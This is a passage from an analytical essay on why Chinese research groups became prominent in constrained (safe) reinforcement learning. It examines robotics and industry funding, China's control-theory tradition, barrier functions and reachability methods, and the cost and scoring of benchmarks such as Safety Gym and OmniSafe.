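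Two notes on safe RL are also a very small sample. A proper audit would cover about ten leading papers and check whether each grant's title mentions robots or vehicles, and whether the grant came before the authors' first paper on the subject. An even better test would check whether researchers who narrowly won robot funding went on to publish more constrained RL than those who narrowly missed it. Nobody seems to have done either.

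### Coal-fired power stations

The best evidence that a practical need produced Chinese work on constraints comes from power stations. The operators of a coal-fired unit continually adjust the supply of coal, air and water to burn the coal efficiently and emit little pollution, but they must also meet the demand for electricity and keep pressures and temperatures within safe ranges. This problem can be written as a CMDP, with efficiency and low emissions as the reward and the safe ranges as constraints. A policy can't learn by trial and error on a working boiler, because nobody will let an untrained policy control one.

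DeepThermal (2022), by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, learns from the records that power stations already keep. It first trains a simulator of the combustion process on these records, then trains a policy on a mixture of real and simulated data. It filters the simulated data because a policy can otherwise learn to exploit the simulator's errors. DeepThermal is one of the few clear cases of a constrained method being used outside the laboratory. The team deployed it in four large coal-fired power stations in China and reported that it improved their combustion efficiency.

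The first version of the DeepThermal paper appeared in February 2021, and the CPQ paper, by three of the same researchers, followed in July. DeepThermal's work on boilers is at least as likely as robotics to have inspired CPQ, although the timing can't prove it. Someone who read only the CPQ paper would probably guess robotics, because its experiments used simulated robots.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues include a table of methods and their uses. For Lagrangian methods, they list industrial process control and power systems, citing Chinese-language papers on controlling computer-run physical systems and scheduling a small electricity grid. For methods descended from CPO, they list robot control. They list driving for neither group, but for methods that change how the agent explores, which are mostly outside constrained RL. This is some evidence against the funding explanation, which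 relies most heavily on driving, though the table contains only examples that Wang and colleagues chose.

Industrial demand explains the work on learning from logs better than robotics grants do, but it explains less of the other work. CUP, P3O and SafeDreamer have no comparable customer, despite P3O's link to JD.com. The demand is also not unique to China, since DeepMind had data-centre cooling in mind for its safety layer in 2018. China may differ in the size of the opportunity, because coal still supplied about 60% of its electricity when DeepThermal appeared. Most large Chinese power companies are state-owned, so this demand comes partly from the state, though the companies offer researchers a problem to solve rather than a call for proposals.

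### The same need in the United States

The US government also funded research on the safety of machines that learn. In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced Assured Autonomy, a programme to check the safety of vehicles and other machines with learned components, both during design and in operation. Its teams worked largely on formal verification, which means trying to prove that a system can't enter a bad state, and on tools that monitor the system as it runs. In 2023 the National Science Foundation opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, and that autumn it announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million.

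These programmes were much smaller than China's robot calls but closer to the subject. US researchers could apply for money specifically to make learning systems safe, whereas a Chinese researcher applying to the 2017 robot call would have had to fit that idea into a project on something else. If direct funding for a topic were what produced papers on it, the United States should have had the advantage.

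The 2017 CPO paper also acknowledges funding from Siemens and Berkeley DeepDrive, a research centre that car companies support. So the link between driving and constrained RL existed in California before the Chinese algorithms appeared, but it did not turn Berkeley into a centre for constrained RL software.

Private investment weakens the contrast further. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026) cites an industry estimate that investors put about $100 billion into robotics from 2018 onward, half of it into American start-ups and about a quarter into Chinese ones. VerWey thinks the total is inflated because it includes loosely related companies. Even so, the Chinese state was not the only large source of money for robotics.

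### More robots, not more safety

Funding does seem to explain why there are so many Chinese robotics papers. Using ETO's data, VerWey reports about 258,000 robotics articles between 2018 and 2023. Chinese organisations contributed to 28% of them and American ones to 16%. Seven of the ten academic institutions with the most articles were Chinese. American articles averaged about 19 citations and Chinese ones about 10.

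Applying the same arithmetic to ETO's AI safety estimates for those years shows that Chinese organisations contributed to roughly 72,000 robotics articles and 5,400 safety articles, a ratio of about thirteen to one. For the United States the figures are 41,000 and 13,500, or about three to one. If robotics research led naturally to safety research, China should have produced more safety articles than the United States. These totals are too broad for a direct test of constrained RL, but they count against any simple version of the claim that robotics funding leads to safety research.

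Autonomous driving was not a Chinese speciality in the English-language record either, despite a decade of contests and research plans. China's specialisation index for autonomy, the ETO category that includes self-driving vehicles, was below 1.

Robotics funding alone doesn't explain why some Chinese researchers chose to work on constraints that limit an expected cost. A robotics grant could just as well have paid them to work on better vision, grasping, motion planning or cheaper motors.

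### The dates

The 2008 programme is too old to explain a burst that began around 2021. The 2017 plan fits better, because universities needed time to open AI programmes and recruit doctoral students, the first of whom would have been publishing by about 2021. That lag is plausible, but it would apply to every other subject in the plan, from brain-inspired chips to virtual reality.

Current policy favours robots even more strongly. *Embodied AI* (2026), a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says the government added AI with a physical body to its 2025 work report and then to the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. New national and regional venture funds are to invest 1 trillion yuan over 20 years in robotics and other emerging technologies, and some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects. Chinese firms made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about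 90% of the world total.

None of this can have caused papers from 2021 or 2022. It might lead to more papers, since humanoids that work beside people will need limits on what they do, and Peking University's SafeVLA is an early example. However, MERICS finds that work on capabilities is far ahead of work on safety. A team from Shanghai AI Lab, East China Normal University and Tsinghua proposed a roadmap for safe embodied AI only in September 2025, when Peking University's Safety-Gymnasium was already two years old.

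## Did the control-theory tradition of Chinese engineering schools cause it?

Chinese engineers were studying how to control machines about fifty years before NSFC opened its first research plan for driverless cars. According to the control-theory explanation, that training mattered more than the later grants, because people who had learned to keep boilers, missiles and cars within their limits took up reinforcement learning and applied the same practice there.

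### Limits in control theory

Control theory is the study of how to make a machine behave as intended by measuring what it does and correcting it. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. Palladium's *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics* (2022) describes the same process in a missile, whose controller receives the velocity and pitch, adjusts the steering mechanism and receives new measurements.

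Control engineers have to account for a machine's physical limits, such as a motor's maximum torque or the pressure at which a boiler may burst, because a plan that ignores them is useless. They often use model predictive control (MPC), which replans at every step with a model of the machine, much as SafeDreamer does, and keeps each planned step within the limits.

A limit on every step is stricter than the average-cost limit of a standard CMDP. In their Chinese-language survey, Wang and colleagues, at a school of information and control engineering, call the two hard and soft constraints. They write that hard constraints suit driving but usually require some knowledge of how the machine behaves, so soft constraints are more common when the agent has to learn without a model.

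### Feasible sets and barrier functions

If $h(s)$ is a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, a state-wise constraint requires $h(s_t)\ge 0$ at every step $t$.

A state that meets the constraint now may still make a later violation unavoidable. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that can brake at no more than 5 m/s². At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. If a wall is 30 metres ahead at that speed, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the crash. The feasible set contains only the states from which some policy can meet the constraint forever. In this example, those are the states where the car is at least $v^2/10$ metres from the wall.

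A planner that doesn't look far enough ahead can leave the feasible set while every step of its plan still looks safe. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied model predictive control (MPC) with a five-step plan to an emergency-braking task. At first the controller favored its other objective over braking, because the danger lay beyond the end of its plan. By the fourth step it was braking as hard as it could, but too late.

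A control barrier function is a margin that prevents this, by limiting how fast the machine may use it up:

$$h(s_{\text{next}})\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,h(s_{\text{now}}),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

If the margin $h$ is 1.0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the next value has to be at least 0.9 and the one after that at least 0.81. The margin can shrink by at most a tenth at each step, so it never drops below zero. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that a smaller $\alpha$ keeps the machine further from the boundary.

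The definition also requires that in every state where $h$ is zero or more, the machine has some available action that satisfies the condition. The car's distance from the wall does not meet this requirement. With steps of 0.1 seconds and $\alpha=0.1$, the condition lets the car hold 20 m/s until the wall is 20 metres away, but the car needs 40 metres to stop.

Distance minus stopping distance does work. At 60 metres from the wall the margin is $60-40=20$, and after the next step it has to be at least 18. The car covers 2 metres per step, so it can hold its speed for one step. After the second step the margin has to be at least 16.2, and holding speed again would leave 16, so the car starts braking early and gently, at about 0.5 m/s², a tenth of its maximum. Engineers can also put the condition into a planner, as *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier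 Function* (2020) does.

Finding a good $h$ takes knowledge of the machine, and a cautious choice rules out many safe states. Reachability analysis computes the feasible set directly. For each state, it finds the best possible control and the smallest margin the machine would ever have under that control. The state is feasible if this margin is zero or more. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a tutorial written mostly at American universities, Wang, Cohen and colleagues find that numerical reachability comes closest to the largest safe set, but only for machines with known equations and few state variables. For machines with more state variables, they recommend neural networks.

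### From Qian Xuesen to adaptive dynamic programming

The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen did more than anyone to bring this subject to China. He wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* in the United States while under partial house arrest, published it in 1954, and returned to China the next year in a prisoner exchange. According to Caltech, its 18 chapters cover topics including the control of systems with many variables. Qian also questioned the usual assumption that the engineer knows the system's properties in advance, an assumption that RL drops. *Qian Xuesen and Engineering Cybernetics* (Zheng, 2001) credits Qian's book with an important part in the move from classical to modern control theory.

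Qian set up China's first operations research group in 1956, with control theory as one of its four main areas, and the Chinese edition of his book came out in 1958. According to the media scholar Wang's *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics*, he recruited two colleagues in 1962 to found the country's first cybernetics laboratory, to meet defence needs. The state protected the field even when it punished the people in it. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Robotics Dream Began in 1972*, officials sent the engineer Jiang Xinsong to hard labour as a "rightist", then called him back in December 1958 to work on industrial automation.

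Control science later became a separate degree discipline in China, at the same level as computer science, and the official degree catalogue has traditionally placed pattern recognition and intelligent systems under it. A Chinese student who wanted to work on machine learning could therefore end up in an automation department. American universities more often spread control across electrical, mechanical and aerospace engineering. China's separate discipline is the most promising part of the explanation because the United States mostly lacked an equivalent.

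*Advances in automation and control research in China* (Cheng, 2009) reviews the field and cites 89 works, on subjects from missile guidance to coal-fired boilers. Reinforcement learning appears in one of their titles, and safety and constraints appear in none. Many of the works are about keeping systems stable despite delays or unknown disturbances. Titles are a crude measure, but they suggest that a focus on constraints was not what set Chinese control research apart shortly before deep RL arrived.

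One line of Chinese control research did lead directly towards RL. Optimal control asks for the action that minimises all future cost, and the answer satisfies an equation that links the value of a state to the value of the next one:

$$V(x)=\min_u\big[\ell(x,u)+V(x_{\text{next}})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the action and $\ell$ the cost of one step. For most machines, the equation is too hard to solve exactly, so adaptive dynamic programming approximates $V$ with a neural network. One common version alternates between estimating the current controller's future cost and changing the controller to lower it. Much of RL works the same way. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) dates the strong ties between the two subjects to the early 1990s.

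Derong Liu and Qinglai Wei, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, became prominent in this school. *Data-based approximate policy iteration for nonlinear continuous-time optimal control design* (2013) cites several such papers from 2011 to 2013, including one on systems with "constrained inputs", meaning limits on the actions. So Chinese researchers were using learning to solve control problems with limits on the actions before deep RL became popular. The paper also cites work by American groups on the same methods.

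Chinese control theory also reached constrained RL indirectly. A 2026 algorithm adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which the Chinese theorist Jingqing Han developed. ADRC estimates the disturbances acting on a system and cancels them. But Berkeley's PID method had already adjusted the multiplier with a textbook controller in 2020.

### A price for every state

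The clearest product of the tradition is the work of Shengbo Eben Li's group at Tsinghua's School of Vehicle and Mobility. The group's feasible actor-critic was motivated by a problem with limits on average cost, which can be met even when the policy is unsafe from some starting states. Suppose the factory robot can start from two docks, and its policy has a cost of 45 from one and 5 from the other. The average of 25 meets the limit, but every run from the first dock exceeds it by 20.

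Ma and colleagues require the expected cost to stay under the limit from every feasible starting state. Each state then needs its own Lagrange multiplier, and since there are too many states to list, a second neural network learns the multiplier as a function $\lambda(s)$. Training lowers

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[-V_r(s)+\lambda(s)\,\big(V_c(s)-d\big)\big]$$

by changing the policy, and raises it by changing $\lambda$. $V_r(s)$ and $V_c(s)$ are the expected total reward and cost from state $s$. At the first dock the price climbs until the robot takes a safer route, while at the second it falls to zero.

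The Lagrange multipliers also indicate which states are infeasible, meaning that no policy can meet the limit from there. In those states the constraint stays violated and the multiplier keeps rising, so Ma and colleagues treat a multiplier above a threshold of 2 as a sign of infeasibility. In one recorded run, the multiplier passed 2 when moving blocks closed in on the robot, then fell after the robot turned and waited and the blocks moved away.

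Ma and colleagues tested the method on two Safety Gym tasks against three methods that limit average cost. They counted an episode as dangerous if more than 10% of its actions were unsafe.

| Task | Result | Feasible actor-critic | CPO | TRPO with Lagrangian | PPO with Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, buttons | Reward | 17.1 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| | Dangerous episodes in 100 | 3 | 73 | 52 | 66 |
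| Car robot, goal | Reward | 7.5 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| | Dangerous episodes in 100 | 8 | 77 | 69 | 47 |

The method greatly improves safety but gives up a lot of reward. On three simulated robots with a speed limit, though, it earned the most reward while staying under the limit. Ma and colleagues also prove, under strong assumptions, that its best reward is at least as high as the best reward under an average limit. But when every starting state is feasible, it can at most match the best policy under the average limit, because they prove that a policy that meets the limit from each starting state then meets it on average too.

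The constraint is still on an expected total, so a robot that hits somebody in one run out of 100 could satisfy it from both docks. Wang and colleagues' Chinese survey also notes that the method gives no hard guarantee and that its training is unstable and sensitive to how the multiplier network updates. Ma and colleagues partly concede these faults.

### A limit on the worst moment

The group's next step removed the averaging over time. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let $g(s)$ be the size of the violation in a state, positive when the robot breaks the rule and negative when it has room to spare. They then train a network to predict the worst violation from each state onwards:

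$$V_g(s)=\max\big\{g(s),\;V_g(s_{\text{next}})\big\}$$

If the violations along a route are −3, −1, 2 and −2, the worst violation from each state onward is 2, 2, 2 and −2, so the policy is already unsafe from the first state. The average is −1, which would hide the collision. The policy maximises reward from feasible states subject to $V_g(s)\le 0$, with a penalty weight for each state as before, and tries to make the worst violation as small as possible from infeasible ones.

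Yu and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known answer, a point moving along a line with limited acceleration. The learned feasible set closely matched the one from a numerical solver, but a planner using a barrier function found a smaller set. In the second test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle that went partly outside its permitted band of heights. With the new method, the drone followed as much of the circle as the band allowed, without violations. With the barrier function, the drone also stayed safe but only flew from side to side. On Safety Gym, the new method had the fewest violations and about as much reward as the other constrained methods.

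These guarantees apply after training. The method explores the edge of the feasible set, so it violates the constraints more often early in training, which matters for a real robot. Its proof assumes finitely many states. The equation for $V_g$ extends one that Jaime Fisac, Claire Tomlin and colleagues published at Berkeley in 2019. Yu and colleagues' contribution was to combine it with reward in a single constrained problem.

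Their paper also cites the Tsinghua group's earlier work on adaptive dynamic programming with state constraints. The 2024 theory by Yang and colleagues, from the same group, explicitly extends the concept of feasibility in MPC to policies that are still learning, whose feasible region grows with training. The group also had funding from the vehicle industry. Both of its algorithm papers acknowledge a joint Tsinghua–Toyota research centre, and the later one also names Horizon Robotics, a Chinese supplier of driving technology, and a state AI programme. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the group's training in control theory from that of its funding.

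### Sorting the groups by background

If control training were the main cause, most of the leading Chinese groups should come from control or vehicle engineering. The table sorts five of them by main field.

| Group | Field | Work | Limit on | Fits the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua's vehicle school | Vehicles and control | Feasible actor-critic; reachability-constrained RL | Cost from each start; worst violation | Yes |
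| China University of Mining and Technology | Control engineering | Survey of safe RL | Reviews both kinds | Yes, as a reviewer |
| Peking and Zhejiang universities | Multi-agent RL and computer science | CUP; Safety-Gymnasium; OmniSafe; Safe RLHF | Average total cost | No |
| Tsinghua's Shenzhen school and JD.com | Machine learning, with driving as a use | P3O; SafeRL-Kit | Average total cost | Weakly |
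| JD.com's city lab and Tsinghua's AI industry institute | Machine learning for industry | CPQ; DeepThermal | Expected total cost | Partly |

This sorting is rough, since a researcher's department is a weak guide to their earlier training. The Chinese survey by Wang and colleagues, for example, has a corresponding author with a doctorate from the Academy's Institute of Automation. Tracing every author's degrees and supervisors would be better. Still, the most productive group on the list, Yaodong Yang's team at Peking University, fits the control-theory explanation worst. It came from multi-agent RL, the study of several learning agents that share an environment, and its algorithms and software mostly use the average-cost limits that control engineers criticise.

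The strongest evidence against this explanation is that most of the Chinese algorithms on OmniSafe's list limit an expected total, an approach that grew out of communication networks and operations research. Control training should have produced mainly state-wise methods, which enforce limits at every step. The survey by Wachi et al. connects barrier functions to such limits, and papers by Ma et al. and Yu et al. both open by rejecting the standard CMDP constraint as inadequate for safety.

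The explanation also has to account for Western work in the same area. Wang and colleagues' Chinese survey describes eight papers on RL with barrier functions or Lyapunov functions, the budget-like functions that DeepMind borrowed in 2018. Groups in the United States or Europe led seven of them, and one comes from Beijing. Control engineers chose these papers for a Chinese control journal, and they had good reason to know the Chinese work.

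### Why didn't Western control groups write as much?

Control researchers in other countries may have done similar work under other names. The 2026 tutorial by Wang and colleagues covers neural barrier functions and RL-based reachability. Fisac, Somil Bansal and Jason Choi, who co-wrote it, have also written papers on reachability with Tomlin. Much of this work concerns safe learning, but a search for "constrained reinforcement learning" would miss a good deal of it. A fair comparison would need to count all these methods for every country.

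The groups also divide the problem differently. Western control researchers often build a safety filter, a form of shield that steps in only when a controller's action would lead out of the safe set. One kind switches to a backup controller at the boundary, much as Recovery RL does, and can make the machine jerk back and forth. Another makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition, much as DeepMind's safety layer does for its own limit. With a filter in place, the engineer can train the task controller by any method, without a cost limit in its objective. Tsinghua's group instead put safety and reward into one learning problem and solved it with Lagrange multipliers, so its papers count as constrained RL.

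Some of the difference may come from what each community rewards. Control engineers value a safety filter with a proof more than a policy that merely violated no constraints in simulation, but a proof usually requires a model of the machine, which takes a long time to find. A researcher who can test a new Lagrange multiplier update rule on a standard simulator avoids that delay. This is a guess, and a weak one about China in particular, since Chinese control engineers value proofs as much as those elsewhere.

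The timing also weakens the explanation. Qian's laboratory opened in 1962, and the Academy's researchers were publishing on adaptive dynamic programming by 2011, but feasible actor-critic appeared only in May 2021. By then deep RL could handle complex robots, and OpenAI had released Safety Gym, where the Tsinghua group tested both of its algorithms.

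## Did cheap experiments, shared benchmarks and conference rules draw researchers in?

Safety Gym, where the Tsinghua group tested its algorithms, was free for anyone to download. A doctoral student choosing a topic needs experiments the laboratory can afford, older results to compare with, and a conference that the university will count towards a degree. Constrained RL provides all three. On this explanation, Chinese students chose it more often than students elsewhere because they were short of advanced chips and under pressure to publish.

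Each of these incentives could work without the others, and they did not start at the same time.

### What an experiment costs

The default script for OmniSafe's benchmark trains 20 algorithms on 6 simulated robots, using five different random seeds (numbers that fix the chance events in a run) for each combination. That makes 600 training runs of 10 million simulator steps each, or 6 billion steps in total. The documentation recommends ordinary processors (CPUs) because the Peking team tested all of these algorithms on them.

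Published speeds for this kind of simulation vary widely. *CRAX* (2026), which introduces a faster simulator, measured Peking's Safety-Gymnasium on three tasks and found that it peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, however many copies ran in parallel. Those figures exclude the time the algorithm spends learning. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a method that hands control to a recovery policy in dangerous states, trained a simulated running robot for 8 million steps in about 3.5 hours, including learning, on four processor cores with no graphics card. *HASARD* (2025) ran OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian with default settings on a navigation task and got only 180 steps per second.

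| Speed taken from | Steps per second | One run of 10 million steps | All 600 runs, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAX, fastest task (simulation only) | 20,000 | 8 minutes | 3.5 days |
| CRAX, slowest task (simulation only) | 3,000 | 56 minutes | 23 days |
| SafeExplorer, four cores | about 635 | 4.4 hours | 109 days |
| HASARD, default settings | 180 | 15 hours | 386 days |

The 600 runs can be done in parallel. The Peking team ran its OmniSafe timing tests on a workstation with 32 cores and a single RTX 3090, a graphics card made for video games. A machine like that could run eight four-core jobs at once and finish all the runs in about two weeks at SafeExplorer's speed, provided the jobs didn't slow one another down.

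A student's paper needs much less computing. Comparing one new method with four old ones on six tasks, with three seeds each, takes 90 runs, or about two days on the same workstation. Most algorithms in FSRL, a library of safe RL code linked to Carnegie Mellon, are advertised as able to solve one circle-driving task in 10 minutes on four processors.

The experiments are cheap partly because the networks are tiny. *CORE-RL* (2026), which trained its policies with OmniSafe for the same 10 million steps, used two layers of 64 units. With 60 sensor readings as inputs and two motor commands as outputs, such a policy has about 8,000 adjustable numbers. The chatbot in the Peking group's *Safe RLHF* has 7 billion, and training it also requires a reward model and a cost model of similar size. At two bytes per number, those three networks take up 42 gigabytes before the training algorithm stores anything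 else, while an RTX 4090, a newer gaming card, has 24 gigabytes of memory.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives some idea of how much more computing constrained RL needs when a large model is added. It used signals from a model that interprets images and text, and its runs took 4,222 GPU-hours in total. On the simplest tasks, training took about 4.5 times as long with the large model as without it. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) needed 144 to 360 GPU-hours for its 18 final Safety Gym runs, and about as much again for earlier trials. A university server with eight RTX 4090s could do the final runs in one or two days. These figures aren't directly comparable with safety training for a chatbot, which would also have to update the large model's parameters.

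All of this depends on simulating the robot. SafeExplorer's 8 million steps would take about 111 hours on a physical robot, and training its recovery policy for a four-legged robot involved 17,723 falls.

Computing demands shaped Western work too. When Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, they called the full set of 18 tasks "computationally taxing" and suggested six for researchers with limited computing power. Their comparison of five algorithms, with three seeds each, took about 10.8 billion steps. The four-legged Doggo robot accounted for five sixths of these because they trained it for 100 million steps per run, instead of the 10 million they used for other robots. OmniSafe's published tables leave Doggo out. When Liu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon tested CVPO on Safety Gym tasks, they made each simulated step longer, shortened the episodes, and fixed the positions of goals and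 obstacles, partly to save computing time.

### Chips at Chinese universities

From late 2022, researchers in China had another reason to favour experiments that run on a workstation. That October, the US government barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips, the usual choice for training large models, to Chinese customers without a licence. A year later it extended the rules to the slower chips Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market and to the RTX 4090. Universities probably had more trouble getting chips than Chinese technology companies, which had bigger budgets and larger stocks. The difference is hard to measure because there seems to be no public count of the chips that Chinese university laboratories own.

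Export controls cannot have caused the burst, because Feasible actor-critic and CPQ appeared in 2021, and P3O and CUP in 2022, all before the first rules took effect. In 2023, with the controls in force, the Peking group moved from small robot policies to language models, whereas a chip shortage would be expected to push research the other way.

A chip shortage could still have kept other groups in the field, but there is no good evidence either way. A fair test would have to account for university laboratories in Europe and North America, which also have far fewer chips than companies do. A student there who can't train a large language model has the same reason to work with simulated robots as a student in China.

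The cost advantage is also changing. CRAX runs its simulations on graphics processors, and at its peak speed of about a million steps per second, it could simulate OmniSafe's 6 billion steps in under two hours. CRAX's own, much larger evaluation took two weeks on one H100 and would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) reports that training with 8,000 parallel simulations reached the usual reward on one task in much less time and stayed closer to the cost limit. Faster simulation makes constrained RL cheaper for everybody, but the greatest gains come from the kind of chip that the 2022 rules cover.

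### How Safety Gym keeps score

OpenAI released Safety Gym on 21 November 2019. Before then, according to Ray and colleagues, researchers tested their methods in different simulated environments and judged the results in different ways, so nobody could tell which method was best.

Safety Gym has three tasks. In Goal, the robot drives to a marked spot, which moves once the robot reaches it. In Button, it presses the highlighted button among several, and in Push it moves a box to a target. Each task can be run with any of three robots at two levels of danger, which makes 18 constrained tasks. In Goal, the lower level has a few hazard zones on the floor, and the higher level adds more zones and some fragile vases. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorizing a path.

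The robot earns a small reward for every bit of progress and a larger one for reaching the goal. Its cost is the number of steps with an unsafe contact, whatever it touched. Ray and colleagues recorded three numbers for each training run:

- the average total reward per episode;
- the average total cost per episode, which should be at most 25;
- the cost rate, meaning all the cost over the whole of training divided by all the steps.

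The cost rate includes the harm done during learning, which the final average leaves out. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a run that swings between costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate as one that stays at 25.

The ranking rule is strict. Any policy that breaks the limit ranks below every policy that meets it, however much reward it earns. Between two policies that meet it, one wins if it does better on reward or cost rate and no worse on the other. To average over tasks, Ray and colleagues divided each result by that of PPO, the ordinary algorithm without a limit:

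$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d}$$

Here $\bar M_c$ is the share of PPO's excess cost that remains. If PPO has a cost of 55 and a new method has a cost of 28, the excess falls from 30 to 3, and $\bar M_c$ is 0.1.

Safety Gym lets users choose the cost limit, but Peking University's libraries kept the limit of 25 that OpenAI had used, and it became the usual setting for later comparisons. This helps make the field easy to enter, because newcomers don't have to decide what counts as safe or defend the choice to a reviewer.

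*CRAX* calls Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe RL with continuous movement, and *HASARD* calls OmniSafe a popular library. Both papers introduce competing test beds, so there was little reason to exaggerate the popularity of these two. These descriptions are not usage counts, but they support the idea that Peking's tools are now the common standard.

### What a results table can show

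The table gives some of OmniSafe's results after 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. PointGoal1 is the lower-level Goal task with the simplest robot. In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot receives reward for speed and a cost for each step above a speed limit. The last column gives the number of tasks, out of the 14 in OmniSafe's tables, on which each method's average cost was within the limit.

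| Method | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 cost | Hopper reward | Hopper cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 25.44 ± 5.43 | 55.72 ± 35.55 | 2,337 ± 942 | 550 ± 238 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.51 ± 3.83 | 22.98 ± 8.45 | 1,392 ± 269 | 11.2 ± 10.0 | 7 |
| CPO | 20.46 ± 1.38 | 28.84 ± 7.76 | 1,714 ± 18 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 6 |
| CUP | 14.42 ± 6.74 | 19.02 ± 20.08 | 1,716 ± 6 | 7.5 ± 5.5 | 7 |
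| P3O | 1.60 ± 3.01 | 31.10 ± 80.03 | 1,232 ± 465 | 16.3 ± 11.4 | 4 |

Every constrained method greatly reduced cost on Hopper, and PPO, trained without a cost limit, exceeded the limit on every task. But the difference in reward between CUP and CPO on Hopper is smaller than the spread in either method's results.

Other conclusions depend on the ranking rule. On PointGoal1, CPO earned more reward than CUP, but its cost was 3.84 over the limit, so it ranks below CUP under Ray and colleagues' rule. The overshoot is probably real, because Ji and colleagues trained CPO on the same task with different code in the Safety-Gymnasium paper and got a cost of 27.44, also above 25. But an engineer who needed a cost of 25 could give CPO a target of about 22 and would probably get a better robot than with CUP.

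P3O's average cost was 31.10, with a spread of ± 80.03. Cost can't be negative, so a spread that much larger than the average means a few terrible results among many harmless ones. For example, if one episode in eight cost 240 and the rest cost nothing, the average would be 30 and the spread 79. Eckel and colleagues criticized expected cost for hiding such rare, terrible results, though here the reported spread reveals them.

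In the same figure, P3O's spread is 2.6 times its average, but the standard deviation of five non-negative numbers can't exceed about 2.2 times their average. The ± must therefore cover more than the five training runs, and it most likely pools many test episodes from each run. A reader can't separate the variation between episodes from the variation between training runs, and only the variation between runs helps a student judge whether their own copy of the method will work.

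The choice of tasks also affects the results. The six tasks in OmniSafe's default script are all speed-limit tasks, and CPO and CUP met the cost limit on all six. On the eight navigation tasks, which have random layouts, CPO never met it and CUP met it once. CUP's average cost on the hardest car-driving task was 174. Plain PPO-Lagrangian, the method in OpenAI's 2019 release, met the limit on three of the eight, more than any of the four constrained methods in the table. Ji and colleagues concluded that the methods differ very little on the speed tasks. A student who runs the default script is therefore likely to get respectable results, even for a method that would struggle on harder tasks.

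An algorithm's code can affect its benchmark results more than the choice of algorithm does. Ji and colleagues compared their own version of CPO with two older ones, including OpenAI's. On PointGoal1, their version exceeded the safety limit by 10%, while the other two reached about twice the limit. On a speed-limited humanoid task, their version earned 71% of PPO's reward and OpenAI's earned 5%. FSRL's documentation also attributes CPO's poor 2019 results to OpenAI's code, and says many later papers repeated the failure by reusing that code. New methods that beat CPO in those papers may have beaten a badly tuned version of it.

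Lagrangian methods have a similar problem. Ji and colleagues warn that these methods are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. If the multiplier starts high, for example, the robot may never learn the task. An author who tunes a new method for a month and the baselines for an afternoon can produce a clear win without inventing anything useful. Nothing suggests that Chinese authors do this more than others, but the temptation grows as a shared benchmark makes more papers possible.

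### The usual paper

Much of the constrained RL literature follows one pattern. A paper changes the rule that updates the policy or the multiplier, proves a bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit, and includes a table in which the new method meets the limit more often, or earns more reward, than four to eight older ones.

Achiam and colleagues' CPO paper from Berkeley set the pattern in 2017 with a new policy update, a bound on constraint cost, and experiments on a few simulated robots. CUP has the same three parts, and P3O replaces the bound with a proof about its penalty. This pattern suits a student with two or three years to produce something. The bound usually adapts an existing proof, the experiments run on a workstation, and a reviewer can check each part separately. The paper also fits in the eight or nine pages that machine learning conferences allow.

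Shared software makes small new ideas easy to find. In the OmniSafe paper, Ji and colleagues sorted their algorithms by where the training data come from and how the method enforces the safety limit. In 2023 the table listed three methods that reuse stored episodes, all of them Lagrangian. A student could take that as a reason to write a version with a projection or a penalty. Carnegie Mellon's CVPO already reused stored data in another way, but OmniSafe didn't include it.

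OmniSafe's adapters reduce the programming further. They also encourage small changes over large ones, because the library gives little help with methods that need a new simulator, a physical robot or a different measure of harm. Eckel and colleagues in Freiburg proposed a new measure, so they had to argue for it from scratch.

Offline RL and multi-agent RL also have free benchmarks, small networks and a familiar kind of paper, so these conditions are not unique to constrained RL. Carnegie Mellon's SCPO follows the same pattern, so it is not unique to China either.

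### The conferences that count

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional society for computing, ranks international conferences and journals in three classes. According to a 2023 summary on CSDN, a Chinese website for programmers, class A covers the very few top venues, where CCF encourages Chinese scholars to "break through". Class B covers well-known and very important venues, and class C covers others that researchers abroad recognize.

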